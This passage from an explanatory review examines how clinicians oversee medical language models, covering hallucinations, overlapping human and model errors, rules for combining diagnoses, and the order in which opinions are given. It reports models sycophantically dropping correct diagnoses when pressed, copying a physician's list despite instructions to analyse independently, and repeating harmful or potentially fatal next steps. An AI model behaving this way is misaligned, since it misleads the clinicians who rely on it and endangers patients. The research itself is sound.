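The residents had an easier comparison than the radiologists. Their reports described the findings in words, and the false risk estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. A resident who reads about a mass with all the features of cancer can see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit. The radiologists had to judge the image themselves, and neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart. The residents also received wrong advice in about half of their cases, which may have kept them suspicious.

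The radiologists' reading time fell during the session, perhaps because they became quicker with practice or started to rely on the suggestions. Neither study included readings without advice, so, like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, they can't show how much harm wrong advice does compared with no advice, only how its effects differ from those of right advice.

### Cardiologists who reported the model's hallucinations

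The most encouraging evidence comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), a trial of AMIE, a Google research system, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nine general cardiologists at Stanford assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, and one of them, chosen at random, could also read AMIE's assessment and ask AMIE questions. Both had the written reports and the raw data, including heart scans and electrocardiograms.

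Specialists in inherited heart disease then graded the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4% respectively.

The cardiologists reported a hallucination of likely clinical significance in 6.5% of cases. In one, AMIE described excessive muscle ridges in the heart's main pumping chamber, although the scan report mentioned none. When the cardiologist asked about them, AMIE withdrew the claim. AMIE also suggested that one of two conflicting measurements of a patient's heart function must be wrong. It had no access to the dates, but the cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests, which explained the difference.

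O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that under a cardiologist's oversight "hallucinations are most often identified". Their data can't establish this, because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own answers to a question after each case. A hallucination that the cardiologist overlooked could not appear in it. In the terms of the formula, the trial measured e × d and not e:

true rate of hallucination = reported rate ÷ detection rate

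If the cardiologists detected 90% of the significant hallucinations, the true rate was about 7%. If they detected only 15.8%, it was about 41%.

The specialists' grades make the second figure unlikely. If every hallucination the cardiologists overlooked ended up in their final assessment, and the specialists recognised it as an error, then at most 13.1% of cases contained an overlooked hallucination, and the cardiologists detected at least 33% of the total (6.5 ÷ (6.5 + 13.1)). This bound is rough, since the specialists may have missed some errors, and some overlooked hallucinations may never have influenced the assessment.

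Another weakness of the reported rate is that some of the "hallucinations" were diagnoses the cardiologist disagreed with, and a disagreement doesn't show whether AMIE or the cardiologist was wrong. A better reason for optimism is that assessments made with AMIE contained fewer errors overall, so its useful suggestions outweighed any harm from its hallucinations.

### Why some reviewers may do better than others

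No trial has directly compared the conditions in these studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that includes the mammography experiment and the trial of AI-trained physicians, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or design-limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The studies can still narrow down the possible explanations for their different results.

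Expertise is the most obvious possible explanation, given the results for junior radiologists and residents, but it does not guarantee that a clinician will notice an error. A cardiologist who reads heart reports every day is well placed to question a finding that appears in none of them. But the primary care physicians who missed two-thirds of the faulty messages were also working in their own field, and would presumably have recognised the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis in an exam question. Clinicians still have to apply their expertise to the text they are checking, and they may lose some of it if they leave too much of the work to the model.

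Time pressure probably matters, but these studies provide little evidence about it. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores relative to the control group. Clinicians may need ample time to review outputs carefully, but having it may not be enough. To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to give clinicians the same outputs but different amounts of time.

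The task may explain more. A physician can approve a drafted message with one click, whether or not she has thought about the patient. The cardiologists had the scans and reports, and they had to fill in an assessment with their own diagnosis and management plan. They could have copied AMIE's answers, but the form at least required them to state a position on each point. This made them more likely to go back to the evidence and notice if AMIE had reported a finding that wasn't there.

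After every case with AMIE, the cardiologists also had to say whether it had hallucinated or missed anything. Nine cardiologists shared the 107 cases, an average of about 12 each, so after the first one they could expect the question and read with it in mind. The dermatology physicians had a similar prompt, since they had to judge every citation, yet they usually gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Asking clinicians to look for errors may therefore help them catch invented findings, which they can compare with a report, more than wrong conclusions with a convincing reference. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors for all clinicians and asking a random half about errors after each case.

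## When do a clinician and a model catch each other's errors?

A second reader helps when the first is wrong and the second is right. Even a clinician who checks every line can correct a model only if she knows the right answer or can find it. When PULSE was wrong, the specialists who used it were rarely right either.

A model's accuracy doesn't show how often it and a clinician can catch each other's errors. Suppose a clinician and two models each diagnose 90 of the same 100 patients correctly. Model A is wrong about the same ten patients as the clinician, so it can't correct any of her errors. Model B is wrong about ten other patients, so at least one of them is right about each patient. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) that hospitals should judge a model by how much its errors overlap with clinicians' errors, as well as by its accuracy.

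### The four outcomes for each case

The clinician and the model can both be right, the clinician alone can be wrong, the model alone can be wrong, or both can be wrong. Amoei and colleagues give the example of an imaginary hospital that has scored 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% | 90.5% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
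| Total | 92.5% | 7.5% | 100% |

The model could correct the clinician in the 8.0% of cases where only she is wrong, and could mislead her in the 6.0% where only the model is wrong. In the 1.5% where both are wrong (the double-fault rate), neither can correct the other.

The clinician's total error rate is 8.0 + 1.5 = 9.5%, and the model's is 6.0 + 1.5 = 7.5%. If their errors were independent, the model would be no more likely to fail in the cases the clinician gets wrong than in any others. Both would then be wrong in:

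0.095 × 0.075 ≈ 0.0071, or 0.71% of cases

The actual rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times as high. A correlation coefficient puts the overlap on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that both readers are wrong about exactly the same cases:

correlation = (b − c × m) / √[c(1 − c) × m(1 − m)]

Here c and m are the total error rates of the clinician and the model, and b is the double-fault rate:

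(0.015 − 0.0071) / √(0.095 × 0.905 × 0.075 × 0.925) ≈ 0.10

The same table gives a ratio of 2.1, which sounds serious, and a correlation of 0.10, which sounds negligible, so the counts are easier to interpret. The clinician is wrong in 95 of the 1,000 cases, and the model is right in 80 of those. If their errors were independent, the model would be right in about 88, so the hospital loses about eight possible corrections because the errors overlap.

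### How many corrections the clinician accepts

A right answer from the model helps the patient only if the clinician adopts it. Let s be the share of clinician-only errors in which she does so, and t the share of model-only errors in which she gives up her right answer for the model's wrong one. In percentage points:

change in total error = −8.0s + 6.0t

With s = 0.5 and t = 0.3, her error rate changes by −4.0 + 1.8 = −2.2 points, from 9.5% to 7.3%. The advice leaves her error rate unchanged when 8.0s = 6.0t, or s = 0.75t. If she accepts half of the useful corrections, the advice helps as long as she adopts fewer than two-thirds of the model's wrong answers.

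The formula assumes that the clinician never changes her answer when the model gives the same one, and never reaches the right answer when her first answer and the model's are both wrong.

Researchers have measured s and t. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of human decisions made with AI advice, four of them medical, on skin cancer and colonoscopy. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Chanda and colleagues found that dermatology physicians who used CORA changed their minds more often. They adopted 64.3% of its correct answers when their own were wrong, and 35.4% of its wrong answers when their own were right. The table applies these rates to the imaginary hospital.

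| How the clinician uses the advice | s | t | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all of it | 0 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Like the people in Berger and colleagues' data | 0.34 | 0.20 | 8.0% |
| The illustration above | 0.50 | 0.30 | 7.3% |
| Like the physicians who used CORA | 0.643 | 0.354 | 6.5% |
| Accepts all of it | 1 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Accepts it only when it is right | 1 | 0 | 1.5% |

A clinician who used advice like the people in Berger and colleagues' data would do worse than one who accepted all of it, because she would reject too many good corrections. Accepting everything may still be unwise, because the model's errors (7.5% of cases) might include more dangerous ones than the clinician's (9.5%). Even a clinician who judged the advice perfectly would still be wrong in the 1.5% of cases where both she and the model err (the double-fault rate).

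In the published counts from the CORA experiment, only the physician was wrong at first in 171 of 736 decisions, only CORA in 48, and both in 44. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions, so shared errors were 1.6 times as common as expected, and the correlation between errors was about 0.15. The formula predicts that the physicians' error rate would fall by 12.6 percentage points. It fell by 11.8, because physicians also abandoned six correct answers that CORA had given. The questions were multiple-choice, and many were answered by several physicians, so the counts don't estimate how often errors would overlap in a clinic.

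### Combining answers by rule

A hospital could also collect the clinician's and the model's answers separately and combine them by a fixed rule, so that nobody has to be persuaded. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,133 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where clinicians practise on cases. Physicians on the platform had already submitted 40,762 differential diagnoses. The researchers asked five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for five ranked diagnoses per case. They used SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, to match different names for the same disease.

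Each diagnosis earns points from every list that includes it:

score = sum of (weight of the source × 1 / rank on its list)

Each source's weight depends on its accuracy on a separate fifth of the cases. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) second, while a model lists pulmonary embolism first and pericarditis second. With equal weights, pulmonary embolism scores 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, pneumonia 1 and pericarditis 0.5. Pulmonary embolism therefore tops the combined list, although the physician ranked pneumonia higher.

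One physician combined with one model did better than either alone. Groups that included one of the two best models or the five-model combination beat physician-only groups of the same size. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually improved a group's results slightly. Adding a physician also improved every model's results, and the weakest model gained the most.

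Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to physicians and models making different errors. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, whereas two models did so more often. Because a case usually has one or a few right diagnoses and thousands of wrong ones, points tend to accumulate on the right diagnosis and be spread across the wrong ones.

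The physicians and models still tended to fail on the same cases. A single physician left the correct diagnosis off the list in 49% of cases, and the most successful model listed it in 51% of those. Both therefore missed it in about 24% of all cases, and no scoring rule could recover it in those. That model missed it in 34% of cases overall, so if its errors had been independent of the physician's, both would have missed it in about 17%.

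When a clinician sees that a model's diagnosis differs from her own, she has a reason to look again, even if both are wrong. For example, she may suspect pneumonia and the model may suggest pericarditis when the patient has neither. If both wrongly name pneumonia, she will probably feel surer of her diagnosis. The double-fault rate counts these two kinds of cases together, so a hospital would learn more by recording them separately.

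Berger and colleagues tested a rule in which a person and an AI system judge a case independently and, if they disagree, a second person decides. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting one person see the AI's answer and decide. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it in 71% of disagreements, about twice the rate at which people accepted correct advice that contradicted them. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

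The rule also takes more staff, because each time the first person and the AI disagreed, another person was needed. They disagreed in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The tasks required a choice between two answers, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, so the results may not apply when there are many possible diagnoses.

Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper bound on what a clinic could expect. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, which may leave out very common illnesses and very difficult ones. The researchers also combined the lists after the physicians had finished, so the study can't show whether a doctor would act on a combined list that contradicted her own.

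### Why both can fail on the same case

Software engineers once hoped to make programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and taking a majority vote of their outputs. This would work only if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random tests.

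Six of the programs never failed, and the rest passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake. Four, for example, had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

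Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. They found 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Most of that drop came from outvoting one very faulty program, which failed on 10,469 tests. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests, because at least two of their programs were wrong on the same inputs.

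The same thing can happen in medicine even if the clinician and the model reason in completely different ways. Suppose one case in ten is hard. The clinician is wrong in 6% of easy cases and 41% of hard ones, and the model in 5% and 30%. Within each type of case, their errors are independent. The overall double-fault rate is then:

0.9 × 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.30 = 0.0027 + 0.0123 = 1.5%

The total error rates are 9.5% and 7.5%, so differences in case difficulty alone would reproduce the imaginary hospital's table. The hard tenth of cases accounts for more than four-fifths of the double faults. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in breast screening, where cancers that are hard for radiologists to find are also hard for AI.

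Some cases are hard for only the doctor or only the model. Huang and colleagues found that PULSE helped doctors most with ultra-rare diseases (incidence below 0.001%), where the doctors did worst on their own. A model may have been trained on descriptions of a disease that the doctor has never seen. It probably has no such advantage when the record lacks a crucial test result, because the result is unavailable to both.

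Models may also pick up clinicians' habits from their training text. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), reviewers found reasoning errors typical of humans in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations of 17 models. The most common included anchoring (holding on to an early impression) and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too soon). The rate ranged from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B.

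This is weak evidence of shared errors because the reviewers used a checklist based on human reasoning, so they were bound to describe the models' mistakes in human terms. Amoei and colleagues add that a clinician and a model can both anchor, but on different patients. A clinician might anchor on a disease she saw last week, and a model on whatever comes first in the prompt.

A clinician and a colleague who gives a second opinion don't make independent errors either. In an experiment on cancer diagnosis described in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Simulated committees of these people, deciding by majority vote, were right 70.5% of the time. They would have been right 75.6% of the time if their members' errors had been independent. A hospital choosing between a model and another doctor as the second reader should therefore ask which shares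 fewer errors with the first reader.

### Measuring the overlap in one hospital

The overlap in errors depends on the patients, the clinicians, the task and the version of the model, so Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure it before adopting a model. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. Staff then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. The hospital fills in the four-outcome table for all cases and for each type of case. It then repeats the exercise with clinicians using the model, because the first table shows only which errors clinicians could correct. Their errors may also become more like the model's once they see its answer.

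The reference standard may be hard to agree on. Bokov and colleagues note that second opinions can change a patient's treatment without changing the diagnosis, and that it isn't always clear which opinion was better.

The hospital also needs a limit for the overlap. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for instance, rejecting a model if the double-fault rate exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. In their example, the limit is about 0.86% (1.2 × 0.71%). The observed rate is 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%), so the model fails. They recommend a stricter limit where an error could cause serious harm.

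Double faults are rare, so the audit needs many cases. A pair passes only if the whole confidence interval for its double-fault rate lies below the limit. Among 1,000 cases, a clinician and a model with independent errors would have about seven double faults, but the hospital could be confident that the rate was below 0.86% only if it found two or fewer. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. If an expert needed ten minutes to score each case, 20,000 cases would take more than 3,300 hours. A smaller hospital could pool cases with other hospitals, but the result might not describe its own patients.

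A limit based on this ratio can also reject the better of two models, because a very accurate model tends to fail only on the hardest cases, which clinicians often get wrong too. For example, a model might be wrong in only 2% of cases, half of which the clinician also gets wrong. If their errors were independent, the double-fault rate would be 0.19%. The actual rate of 1.0% is more than five times as high, so this model fails the test by a wider margin than the original one. Yet it leaves fewer errors that neither the clinician nor the model can correct. With s = 0.5 and t = 0.3, it would also lower the clinician's error rate by about 4 points, compared with 2.2 for the original. The four counts are therefore a better basis for the decision than the ratio alone.

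The counts also go out of date. A new model version can be more accurate on average but make more of its errors on cases clinicians get wrong, so Amoei and colleagues want a new audit after every major update. They know of no hospital that has published the four counts for its own unaided clinicians and a fixed version of a language model.

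## Does it matter who gives an opinion first?

In the study by Zöller and colleagues, physicians and models gave their diagnoses separately, so neither could copy the other's mistakes. In a clinic, either the clinician or the model usually answers first, and the other sees that answer before responding. A wrong diagnosis can then pass from either one to the other, and their errors overlap more than when they work separately.

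### Two orders of work

When the model goes first, the clinician pastes the case into the software, reads the model's diagnoses and suggested tests, and then writes her own answer. The model's answer depends only on the case, but the clinician can anchor on its top diagnosis.

When the clinician goes first, she records a diagnosis and plan before opening the software. She then pastes in the case and her answer, reads the model's comments, and keeps or changes what she wrote. She forms her first answer independently, but including it can anchor the model, making her diagnosis more likely to appear in its list. She may also cling to her answer because people are reluctant to reverse a decision.

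In the interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), general practice trainees in Germany typically formed their own ideas before using a model to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Interviews can't show whether the trainees managed to avoid being persuaded.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured the effect of order with an image-reading program, not a language model. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the program's estimates from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own answers. The program put a red triangle next to any finding with an estimate of 60% or more. Findings just above and just below 60% had almost the same estimates, so a jump in the radiologists' answers at that point must come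 largely from the triangle.

Radiologists who saw the program's estimates from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing them reported 25% and 40%. The second group then revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the program.

The first group was 91% accurate and the second 90%. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the first group was two points more accurate when the program was right and four points less accurate when it was wrong. With so few radiologists, chance could explain these gaps, but they fit the idea that anchoring makes people more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong.

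### A trial of both orders with GPT-4

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders, with either the physician or a language model giving the first opinion. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers recruited 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training and nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with a long prompt. Each had an hour for up to six vignettes. The vignettes and the 19-point grid were the same as in Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial.

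In one arm, 27 physicians pasted the vignette into the model and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using their usual sources, then pasted the vignette and their answers into the model. The model could also write a synthesis, a table that showed whether each diagnosis came from the clinician, the model or both, and listed the evidence for and against it. The synthesis was standard in the second arm and optional in the first. Physicians in both arms could question the model before submitting a final answer.

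| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without the model | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then consulted the model | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's answer first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Clinicians scored higher with the model than without it in both orders, by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) when the model's opinion came second and 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) when it came first. The difference between the two orders was 3.0 points (−1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for either order. Neither group scored higher than the model alone.

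Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9% higher than the others (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which were worth four of the 19 points. These parts of the grid would affect a patient most, but this was one of several secondary comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. Among physicians who answered first, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12.

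The unaided score of 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians in the second-opinion arm. Their gain is therefore the difference between the same people's first and revised answers, and some of it may come from taking a second look. They might also have tried less hard the first time because they knew they could revise. Lower effort seems unlikely to explain much, since unaided doctors in the 2024 trial had a median of 74%.

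The 2024 trial found no clear benefit from GPT-4 on these cases. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their collaborative design, but a facilitator also showed their physicians how to paste in the whole vignette, which solved the problem of poor prompts, and only 8% had never used such a tool, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The researchers planted no errors, so the scores don't show which order makes a clinician better at rejecting wrong advice.

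### When the second opinion repeats the first

The customised prompt told the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. The facilitator noticed that in some transcripts the model seemed not to have done this. After the trial, the researchers checked a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each arm, to see whether the model's supposedly independent list contained a physician's diagnoses.

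When the model answered second, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases (14 of 29). When it answered first, with no physician's answer in its input, its list included all three in only 3% (1 of 29). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample was small and covered only two of the six vignettes, but the difference in diagnoses is so large that it is hard to attribute to chance.

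When the model's five diagnoses included all of the physician's, at most two could be new to her. She also couldn't tell whether the model had reached the same diagnoses independently or was repeating hers. In both arms, at least 96% of physicians said that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list. Some of those in the second-opinion arm were probably reassured by diagnoses that the model had simply repeated from their list.

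Lopez and colleagues studied this kind of steering on a larger scale, using 61 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested eight models, most of them at several reasoning settings, which control how much text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. That made 21 variants. Each variant answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

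- the case alone
- the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, drawn from the journal's discussion
- the case with misleading input, in which the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might propose

In one case the correct diagnosis was pernicious anaemia, which results from a lack of vitamin B12. The misleading next steps included sending the patient home with iron tablets.

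The expert's input raised the share of runs that listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting to 44.2 for a version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning. Misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 variants. GPT-4o's share fell the most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at the high setting was essentially unaffected.

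Part of the gain from expert input comes from the model repeating the expert's list. The list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model that copied it in full would score 100% without reasoning, and the clinician would learn nothing new. All 21 variants also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, which is better evidence of reasoning because copying a list doesn't identify the correct item. Still, picking the answer from a short list is easier than finding it unaided. Lopez and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

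The misleading condition is more relevant to oversight, because a clinician most needs a second opinion when she has missed the diagnosis. GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 56.6% of runs when it received the case alone, but in 26.8% after the misleading input. A mistaken clinician would more than halve her chance of being corrected if she showed GPT-4o her list first.

The researchers found the same danger in answers that real physicians had typed. They gave GPT-4o 25 answers from the trial by Everett and colleagues. In each, the physician had missed both the diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. On three of the five vignettes, GPT-4o's list still always contained the correct diagnosis. On a fourth, the rate fell from 100% to 77.5%, and on the fifth, from 90% to 2.2%. An average across many cases can therefore hide a few in which steering removes almost all the value of the second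 opinion.

The models also repeated harmful next steps. Clinicians rated how much harm 246 of the misleading steps could cause, and the published percentages imply that they judged 27 to be potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 21 of those 27 (77.8%) in at least one of its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro at the high setting repeated 3 (11.1%).

### How models respond to an argument

Lopez and colleagues also tested open disagreement. When a model had chosen the wrong diagnosis, they gave it a clinician's argument for the right one, and when it had chosen the right diagnosis, they argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o switched 100% of the time when the argument was for the right diagnosis and 97.0% of the time when it was for the wrong one, so its agreement was almost no evidence of who was right. GPT-5, when set to reason before answering, gave up a correct diagnosis in only 6–7% of runs, but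 accepted a valid correction in only 26–28%.

Clinicians' opinions were sometimes more persuasive without reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 42.9% of runs when the clinician explained her view and in 73.9% when she simply stated it. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a bare statement as an expert's judgement, but they did not test this. A busy doctor is more likely to state a diagnosis than to list the findings that support it.

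Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. A clinician can see it happen when the model changes its answer during their conversation. Steering is harder to notice because the model presents her diagnoses as part of its own analysis.

Newer models still change their diagnoses under pressure. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with patients who held a wrong belief about their illness and pressed it over three turns. The models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's in 23.2% of cases overall, and in 32.1% when the wrong belief closely resembled the correct diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, but both still switched in some cases. The study concerns patients' beliefs, so the rates for a clinician's opinion could be higher or lower.

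### Two ways to reduce steering

Lopez and colleagues tested two remedies that a hospital could apply without retraining a model. The first, a majority filter, runs the same request 20 times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. This works if a model repeats a harmful suggestion only occasionally.

The second is to tell the model that the clinician may be wrong. In one version, a sentence before the clinician's list said that she was not confident and might have made errors. In another, the model's standing instructions described her as inexperienced and prone to mistakes. A third combined the two. The researchers tried all three on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

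The table shows the share of harmful steps that the models repeated.

| Possible harm | 21 variants, in any of 20 runs | 21 variants, in most runs (kept by the filter) | Three models, in most runs | Three models told of the clinician's doubt, in most runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
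| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The filter probably helps less than the first two columns of figures suggest. They count a step as repeated even if it appeared in only one run of 20, but a clinician who asked once would have a 5% chance of seeing that step. The filter can also make a clinician more likely to see a common error. If a model repeats a harmful step in 80% of runs, a clinician who asks once has a 20% chance of not seeing it, whereas the filter will almost always keep it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal steps in most runs.

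The filter also removes good advice. When the researchers applied it to an expert's helpful next steps, it kept 73.1% and discarded 20.5%, and the models had never repeated the rest. Those steps came from the clinician's own input, so the study doesn't show how many of the model's own useful ideas, which are the reason for consulting it, the filter would discard.

Telling the model about the clinician's doubt had a broader effect. Misleading input had cut GPT-5's rate of listing the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and all three wordings of the statement closed the gap. They also closed it for Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered too. No wording reduced the benefit of an expert's list. Software could therefore add such a statement to every request without anyone having to know when the clinician is wrong, which matters because mistaken clinicians often feel sure.

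The wording makes it hard to say why the sentence worked. It combined doubt with an instruction to do an independent, unbiased analysis and not to let the clinician's reasoning affect the model's conclusions. The model's standing instructions already required independence, so repeating that instruction next to the list may have helped as much as the doubt did. The added wording also did little to move the correct diagnosis back to first place for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run without the added wording and between 37.0% and 51.9% with it.

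A hospital can also choose a model that is harder to steer, or pay for more reasoning. Misleading input lowered GPT-5's rate of correct diagnoses by 10.4 percentage points without reasoning, and by 1.7 to 4.4 points with reasoning set to low, medium or high. More reasoning did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5. Resistance also has a drawback, because the Gemini models repeated the fewest harmful steps but also took up the fewest helpful ones.

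### Keeping the two opinions apart

Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians who use an easily steered model get its list of possible diagnoses before they type their own. This order keeps the clinician's list from influencing the model's, but it exposes the clinician to anchoring. For a model that is hard to sway, they suggest treating its answer as a separate second opinion rather than the start of a discussion.

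A hospital can keep the clinician's and the model's first opinions independent of each other. The software can send the model the case without the clinician's answer, then hide the model's answer until she has committed to her own. In the study by Huang and colleagues, some junior specialists followed a similar order, making their own diagnoses first and revising them after seeing PULSE's output. They did about as well as those who had the output from the start, but the groups were too small to show which order is better.

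When a diagnosis is uncertain or a mistake would be dangerous, it seems best for the clinician and the model to answer without seeing each other's answers. This keeps their opinions independent, and there is little evidence that clinicians do better when they see the model's answer first. It matters less for a narrow question, such as whether a drug causes fatigue, because the clinician may not have an opinion the model could bias.

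Physicians may take longer when they commit to an answer before seeing the model's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, they spent an average of 631 seconds on a case when the model came first and 688 when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. Over 20 patients, a 92-second gap would add about half an hour to a doctor's day. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image in either order.

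Someone still has to settle disagreements between the two lists. If the model synthesizes them, it sees the clinician's list, which Lopez and colleagues warn can reintroduce steering. Showing the lists side by side avoids this but leaves the decision to a clinician who has already committed to one of them.

The hospital could instead combine the lists by a fixed rule. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) found in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* that the pooled diagnoses of as few as two independent physicians were more accurate than those of individuals. Accuracy kept rising in groups of up to nine. Zöller and colleagues later obtained similar gains from adding a model. But a clinician would still be needed to examine the patient again or order the test that would decide between two diagnoses.

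In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, adding a third reader improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong. At the rates of disagreement in those data, 100 cases would need between four and eight hours of another clinician's time if each disagreement took ten minutes to settle. A hospital might use a third reader only for disagreements that would change a patient's treatment.

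None of these experiments tested the order of opinions in the care of real patients. Everett and colleagues describe their results as a source of hypotheses because the physicians worked from vignettes. Lopez and colleagues did not have clinicians read the models' output, so their study can't show how many of the repeated errors a clinician would have caught.

It is also harder to keep the two opinions independent in real consultations. The clinician usually writes the description that the model receives, so her suspicions can affect its answer even if she never types a diagnosis. A clinician who suspects a strained muscle may not ask about a recent long flight, and the model then lacks a clue that the patient could have a blood clot in the lung.

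In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a voice-based system made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information. An early suggestion could prompt the physician to ask the missing question about the flight, or it could keep them asking about the model's first guess. The study reports a signal of overreliance. To find out which order is safest, researchers would have to randomly assign real consultations to different orders and follow the patients long enough to learn which diagnoses were wrong.

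## Can training, explanations or confidence signals direct clinicians' scrutiny?

A clinician can't check every claim a model makes, whether she or the model answers first, so she needs to look hardest at the outputs most likely to be wrong. A hospital can try to help by training her, showing her the model's reasons or a confidence value, or hiding the advice most likely to mislead her.

Making her more suspicious of everything doesn't achieve this. In the imaginary hospital that Amoei and colleagues describe, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of cases and only the model in 6.0%. If she adopts 50% of the useful corrections and 30% of the model's errors, her error rate falls by 2.2 percentage points. Suppose a general warning halves both rates:

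−8.0 × 0.25 + 6.0 × 0.15 = −1.1 points

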